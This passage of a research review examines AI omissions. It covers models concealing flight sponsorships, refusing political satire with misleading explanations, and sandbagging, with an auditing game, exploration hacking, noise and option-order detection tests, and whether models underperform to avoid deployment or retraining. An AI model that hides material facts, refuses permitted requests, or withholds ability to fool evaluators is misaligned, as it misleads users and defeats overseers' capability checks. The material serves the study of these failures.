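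Detection improved when the model listed every fact in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. The model could then look for specific facts instead of searching for an unknown omission. Even so, the two versions of this method flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and raised false alarms on about 3% and 6% of complete notes.

More capable models don't necessarily find more of what is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers. Small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, found only 10% to 15% of the missing answers, although they readily suggested additions to lists that were already complete. A much more capable model suggested more additions, but on lists with a definite complete answer, the researchers couldn't distinguish the rate at which it flagged omissions from its false alarm rate.

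An auditor should therefore ask a model whether the travel assistant's answer mentions the 7:40 flight, then the 9:15, and so on through the list, rather than ask what the assistant left out. The judging model that Noels and colleagues used likewise considered each crime or right separately. But someone still has to write the list, and the check won't cover any flight missing from it.

### Omissions that help a sponsor

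In their flight-booking experiments, Wu and colleagues listed every flight and its price in the prompt. Their main test recorded which flight a model recommended, which doesn't establish omission, because a model can recommend an expensive flight and still mention the cheap one. The best evidence of omission comes from their second test, which looked at what models conceal when they bring up a sponsored alternative.

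Rates of concealment varied widely between models. When Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight, it never concealed the prices but did not disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 also rarely concealed prices, but it left out the sponsorship 89% of the time. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, concealed prices about 90% of the time.

A model determined to sell the more expensive flight would have a strong reason to hide the price, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.1 usually gave the price and left out the sponsorship. This looks more like a failure to treat sponsorship as something the customer needs to know than like a sales strategy. In either case, a customer who doesn't know who is paying for the advice may trust it too much.

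Wu and colleagues also tested whether models responded to the booking company's commission, which they set at 1%, 10% or 20%, and to the customer's wealth. A model trying to maximize the company's revenue should recommend the sponsored flight more often as the commission rises. Most models adjusted to the customer's finances but responded less consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate had little room to rise. Still, the results are more consistent with models loosely following an instruction to favour sponsors than with models trying to maximize commission.

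Instructions don't fully explain a model's recommendations. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it generally recommended the sponsored flight more often than it did without that instruction.

Asking for a neutral comparison table worked well on ten open-weight models and also eliminated sponsored recommendations in two OpenAI models that Maier and colleagues tested. This request doesn't solve the problem when the sponsored product is harmful, such as a predatory loan. A customer who doesn't realize a loan is predatory may not know what to compare it with.

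### Refusing to criticise governments

Governments can also benefit from what models leave out. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its requests included protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

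On average, the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones, but the patterns behind these averages were very different.

| Model | Refusals for permissive places | Refusals for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
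| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Most refusals are obvious to the user, unlike an omitted flight. But the Board also counted answers that avoided the task, such as a limerick that was supposed to mock a leader but contained no criticism. The figures therefore include some undisclosed omissions, but they don't show how many.

The Board sent each request five times. A model that refuses all five could still have a true refusal rate as low as 55%, by the same arithmetic as before. The averages combine many requests, so they are more reliable than the result for any one leader.

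The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, and in one reply claimed that it couldn't make such material about any political figure in any country. Yet it made all five flyers requested criticising President Trump and all five criticising King Charles III. Changing the name in the request was a better way to find out what the model would do than reading its explanations.

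### Whose objective does an omission show?

Suppose a model leaves out criticism of a government. The omission might serve the model's own objective, its developer's or the government's. It might also come from gaps in the model's training text and serve nobody's current purpose.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found that models from China refused more of the study's 145 political questions than models from elsewhere, and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so it can't be entirely due to differences in technology or markets. Pan and Xu think government regulation may be an important cause, but their study is observational and doesn't establish this.

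It helps to find out where in the system the omission happens. In Russian, GigaChat refused 33.5% of the requests Noels and colleagues analysed, and nearly all of those refusals were preset messages. A filter the company placed around the model probably produced them, so they reveal the company's policy and hardly anything about the model's goals.

Other omissions come from the model itself. The Oversight Board accessed the DeepSeek models through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on computers in the US, and switched off the extra content filters. Those refusals must therefore have come from training, whether or not anyone intended them, rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's own servers.

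The developer's home government also can't explain the whole pattern, since Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro come from American companies. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thailand's laws against insulting the king don't apply. The models may have learned to be careful about subjects that could get someone arrested, which would be a concern for the user's safety, even if misplaced here. The Board says it can't determine the cause.

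The results for Taiwan show how easily an observer could attribute a model's refusals to the wrong government. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for material critical of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, so its laws can't be the reason. The model may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as contentious because of the island's dispute with China.

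A government can also influence a model without the developer's knowledge. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research which found that even Western models avoid subjects banned in China when asked in simplified Chinese characters, the standard in mainland China. The effect disappeared with traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, probably because censors had removed those subjects from much of the simplified Chinese text that the models learned from. If so, the omission reflects a government's objective, but the model has no goal of protecting that government. Some of the missing facts may be unrepresented options for the model.

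Bias in a developer's favour is just as hard to attribute. In the tests by Betley and colleagues, Claude models favoured Anthropic when estimating the risk of an AI bubble, GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. All three developers have a commercial interest in favourable answers, so that interest alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic may not have wanted its models to behave this way. If a model's answers favour its developer against the developer's wishes, the objective belongs to the model, in the sense that the model's choices promote that objective.

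*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), the source of the data Noels and colleagues used, also reports differences between models from the same country. American models differed from one another in how they portrayed people associated with progressive values, and Chinese models for the international market differed from those for the domestic market. An observer who knows only a model's country of origin therefore can't safely say whose views it reflects.

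The best evidence comes from situations in which the possible beneficiaries want different things. If a travel assistant leaves out the cheap flight only when the booking company instructs it to favour sponsors, the omission serves the company. If it favours the same airline under every company's instructions, the cause is more likely to be its training. An observer could then give it a task in which recommending that airline would hurt the model's developer. If the assistant still recommends the airline, the developer's interests are a poor explanation, and the observer should check whether models from other developers also favour it.

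## How can deliberate withholding be told from inability?

A traveller can check whether a travel assistant knows about a flight by asking for that flight by name. It is harder to check whether a model that wrote slow code could have written fast code, because nobody has a list of everything the model can do. A model that is sandbagging and a model that has reached its limit may produce the same poor work.

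The difference between withholding and inability matters most when a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If the model could have done better in the tests, they may release it with too few safeguards.

### Why training can't reward what a model never tries

Developers often use reinforcement learning to find out how well a model can perform. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely in future. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study how a model could undermine this by strategically changing what it tries. Their formal definition of exploration hacking has two conditions:

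- On a significant share of the training tasks, the model almost never produces the good attempts.
- The model could produce them.

They suggest two ways to show that a model meets the second condition. Either it produces good attempts when the request is reworded slightly, or it does so after a small change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They offer both as rules of thumb and invite improvements.

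The first condition matters because of how the training works. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one attempt out of four succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

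With groups of eight attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten will have at least one success in 57% of its groups. If it succeeds one time in 10,000, the share falls to 0.08%, and even 1,000 groups have only a 55% chance of containing a single success. A model that can't do the task would produce the same flat results, so the developer can't tell from the results alone whether the model rarely succeeds or is unable to.

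Jang and colleagues found that models trained to withhold their abilities resisted some later reinforcement learning. Training the same models on examples of correct work restored their performance within about ten steps in one test and 100 in another. This training did not depend on the models to make good attempts, because the examples supplied them.

Neither condition mentions a motive, and a model can nearly meet both without deliberately withholding anything. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect. Current models can easily write one when asked, so the option was available to them, but there is no sign that they were withholding it. They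 may have learned from published papers that researchers prefer to predict an effect.

### Supplying the missing option

A tester can investigate a missing option by giving it to the model. Suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up a program that looks for duplicate customer records by comparing every record with every other. The model suggests a few small improvements but doesn't suggest sorting the records first, which would put duplicates next to each other. The tester can show the model the sorting approach beside its own best suggestion, ask which is faster, and then ask it to write the code.

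| What the model does | Most likely explanation | Why the tester could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises sorting as better and uses it well | It hadn't thought of sorting, or had withheld it | The result fits both explanations |
| Judges sorting worse | It has a different objective, or has misjudged the speed | Sorting may have a real drawback that the tester missed |
| Can't write working code that sorts | It lacks the ability | A sandbagging model could fail on purpose |

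The first result doesn't prove withholding, because recognising a good option is usually much easier than inventing it. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. Working up through the prime numbers, they would have to try 23 of them. If they were told that the answer is 83 and 97, they could check it with one multiplication.

If each of a model's proposals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the sorting approach, the model needs about 700 proposals for an even chance of reaching it, but only one comparison to identify it as faster.

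Experiments on research tasks suggest that this gap is large in current models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

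A tester can help distinguish withholding from inability by giving hints before the answer. For example, the tester could ask for twenty more approaches, then mention that the order of the records might matter, and finally name sorting. A model that finds the approach after a vague hint was probably close to finding it without one. To treat this as evidence of withholding, the tester also needs to know how often the model finds similar approaches unaided when it has no reason to hold back.

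Carelessness is a serious alternative to deliberate withholding as an explanation for missing options. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A model that settles for the first idea that works will never consider many good options, whatever its goals are. Language models can also favour their own output when judging, so a model that rates a supplied option below its own may just be biased.

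Some innocent mistakes look like sabotage. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who already suspected Astra of making other models look weak could easily have taken this as confirmation.

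### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging when other researchers were trying to fool them. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

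The password let the organisers check whether a model was really sandbagging. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. The benign models could score no more than five points below the models they were made from. The red team could also give any model odd habits that didn't affect its scores, such as switching languages halfway through its reasoning.

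The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be benign. It had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them too. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
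|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the small comparison model | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the blue team judged only one of the five correctly. It accused all three benign models and wrote that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Training raised its score to two out of five. Its stated confidence was probably exaggerated, since it couldn't win without stating at least 90% confidence that each sandbagger was sandbagging.

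The blue team began by reading the models' answers, with help from AI agents that looked for suspicious mistakes. They found nothing incriminating in Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. One of its mistakes looks like an ordinary slip. The question asked how many instruments someone has, given a clarinet, a flute, five trombones, four other instruments and some furniture. Cedar wrote a numbered list, gave the chairs a number while noting that they weren't an instrument, and answered 8 instead of 11.

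Meanwhile, the benign models raised suspicion. An AI agent noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions and suggested that the model might be aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. The team found it suspicious that Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, although Yew was a copy of their benign baseline model. They had expected Yew to be more capable because it appeared to be larger.

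Changing the prompt didn't help much either. The blue team tried many instructions, including Bible verses, on the theory that a sandbagging model would improve more than a benign one. But benign models often improved too, sometimes after prompts that had nothing to do with the task, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Oak's score on the hacking challenges did rise by eight points, which led the team to correctly suspect it of sandbagging. The team also tried to get models to reveal that they were sandbagging, but this failed.

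Probes did better. The team trained them to distinguish a model's internal activity when it pretended to be an honest character from when it pretended to be a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores across many tests. But they also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, so Baobab triggered them too. They didn't work on Oak at all. The team wasn't sure what the probes were detecting, and gave Cedar's scores too little weight.

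An earlier practice game suggests why the final one was so hard. Its benign models had no odd habits, and the blue team accused none of them. The team also caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. That model had learned to underperform from examples produced by a model told to do badly, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

### Why one correct example worked best

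The blue team's most effective method was to train a model on a single example of a stronger model solving a problem from the test. The team repeated the example many times and kept the version of the model that scored highest. On the tests where Cedar was sandbagging, its scores rose by roughly as much as it had been holding back. The blue team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the hacking challenges, but the researchers found after the game that one example raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

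A model can't learn much about dozens of different hacking challenges from one solved example. If the example raises its score on all of them, the model probably had most of the ability already. The example also shows the model a good attempt directly, as in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, so the model doesn't need to have produced one itself.

However, benign models can also have unused ability. Baobab's score on the science questions rose by ten points, and the small comparison model gained ten points on some of the reasoning questions. In noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves in the example. Oak's result was also misleading about the amount of sandbagging, because the password raised its score by only 13 points.

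A rise in score is weak evidence of sandbagging when sandbagging is rare. In a hypothetical case where a ten-point rise is three times as likely in a sandbagging model as in a benign one, seeing that rise increases the probability of sandbagging from 1% to only about 3%.

A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need to tell deliberate withholding from inability. The training removes both deliberate and ordinary underperformance, so Taylor and colleagues recommend using it whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. The example has to come from the right test, though. Examples from other tests helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which was sandbagging on only one test. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't improve their scores at all.

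These results come from ten models, including those in the practice game, and one blue team. Models that underperform because of a password may also be easier to fix than a model that underperforms to protect a goal. A model with such a goal might do well whenever it detected training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. For open-ended work such as research, developers may have no correct examples to train on.

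### Adding noise and reordering answers

Researchers have also tried adding random noise to a model's weights, which normally makes the model worse. But if the model has learned to suppress an ability, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it destroys the ability, and performance may briefly improve. In Jang and colleagues' models, moderate noise raised accuracy in the situations where the models had learned to underperform and lowered it in the others.

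After their game ended, Taylor and colleagues tested the models with added noise. They divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where they were performing well. This average difference is real but too small to identify a particular case with any confidence. Models that were only prompted to sandbag had typically reached a ratio of about 2.

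Picking the best of several scores can also push the ratio above 1 by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and each measured score has a standard deviation of five points. The best of ten independent scores will average about 58%, which gives a ratio of about 1.15 even if the added noise has no effect. A tester therefore needs results from benign models for comparison, as well as access to the weights.

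Multiple-choice tests are an easier way to get evidence of deliberate withholding. Psychologists who suspect someone of faking memory loss sometimes give them a test with two options per question. A person who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right out of 50 is about 0.3%, so someone who does that badly probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

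*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an attempt to apply this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. None of them scored significantly below chance. One model, Llama-3-8B, was choosing certain positions in the list, so Cacioli ran a larger experiment on three models with 2,000 ten-option questions. In some conditions, Cacioli moved every option to a different letter.

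Only Llama clearly followed the instruction to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. It chose option E 51.2% of the time, and 49.9% of the time after the options were moved. After the move, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% of the time when it was at A. So it was mostly choosing by position rather than working out the right answer and avoiding it.

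Cacioli measured how evenly the model spread its answers, using normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log(p) / log(10)

Here p is the share of answers that went to each letter, and the sum runs over all ten letters. Choosing all the letters equally often gives an entropy of 1, and always choosing the same one gives 0. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 under honest instructions to 0.681 under the instruction to underperform.

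A tester who sees only a model's answers could check for this pattern. But the pattern came from one small model openly following an instruction, and Cacioli notes that a more sophisticated model might choose its wrong answers by their content. The test planned in advance was also inconclusive, because Llama chose the same letter before and after the move on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold.

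Nobody yet knows how often other kinds of prompt produce the same pattern in models that aren't sandbagging. Some of the weaker models in Kireyev's hotel-booking test also kept choosing a particular position in the list, although they had no apparent reason to hide anything.

Better knowledge of how sandbagging works inside a model could lead to more precise tests than those that use random noise. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers an account of how it works in models deliberately built to sandbag. According to the paper's ethical statement, someone could use the same knowledge to train models to sandbag in ways that resist the tests.

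### Is the model just following instructions?

In most of these experiments, researchers trained or instructed the models to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that much of the evidence for AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, has this weakness. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, which lost credibility after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

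One of Summerfield and colleagues' examples is the paper that introduced the term "sandbagging" for language models. In that study, researchers told models to answer incorrectly when a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the models did so. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out the much less worrying explanation that models tend to do what they are told.

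Another study is harder to explain that way. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse than it had without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Nobody had told it to fail, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the reason to fail. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers need a theory of how models choose between conflicting goals before they call such results scheming.

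An omission may not be deception. In one experiment, a model working for a fictional car company followed a request to post positive comments about the company's research. When an auditor later asked about unethical requests, the model didn't mention this one. The experimenters called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical. A tester could have checked by naming the request and asking the model directly whether it was ethical.

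The best available reply comes from Jang and colleagues, who also examined leading models that they hadn't trained to underperform. They began with prompts that explained the training situation and supplied a strategy for underperforming, then removed these parts step by step until they told the model only that it was in reinforcement learning.

Some models with enough information about their training explicitly reasoned about limiting what they tried. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when the prompt stated it, which makes the behavior hard to explain as simple obedience to the prompt.

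Reasoning about a plan is different from carrying it out. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models are limited mainly by their low tendency to act on such plans, not by an inability to think of them. The experimenters also arranged what the models would discover, so the results don't show how often sandbagging happens in ordinary use.

User complaints can't show whether a model is deliberately withholding or is unable to do better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, advises users of GPT-6.2 Astra to worry about sandbagging, but also says the model has great difficulty working out what a user wants. A model like that would often do disappointing work without holding anything back.

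A better experiment would keep the structure of the conflict but make the story harmless. Summerfield and colleagues suggest instructing a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as much as between completing a task and shutting itself down, the researchers have probably measured how it handles contradictory prompts, not a wish to avoid shutdown.

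### Withholding without a known motive

Cedar is a very clear case of withholding, because it could do better when given the password. But that doesn't show that it had a goal in underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think training Cedar to imitate a weaker model may have given it something like a reflex, without any understanding that it was underperforming or any reason to do so.

A model in ordinary use might withhold its abilities for several reasons. A developer might have trained it to hide dangerous abilities from outside testers. Or the developer might have only suppressed those abilities while trying to remove them, or accidentally taught the model to give poor answers while training it to stop refusing requests. The model might also be protecting a goal of its own by avoiding training that would change its values, or trying to keep dangerous knowledge from people who could misuse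 it. Jang and colleagues used a separate category for underperformance motivated by safety when they sorted models' responses.

A tester can try to distinguish some of these explanations by varying the question and the consequences of a high score separately.

| Possible explanation | Dangerous question, score has no consequences | Harmless question, high score leads to retraining |
|---|---|---|
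| Keeping dangerous knowledge from users | Underperforms | Performs normally |
| Avoiding retraining | Performs normally | Underperforms |
| A trained habit of doing badly on tests | Underperforms | Underperforms |

This works only if the model believes what it reads about the consequences. The model may also treat a warning about retraining as a cue to play an AI system that fears retraining. The tester could check for this by telling the model that a high score will lead to something trivial, such as a change in a chart's colour. If its performance drops just as much, the threat of retraining probably isn't the reason.
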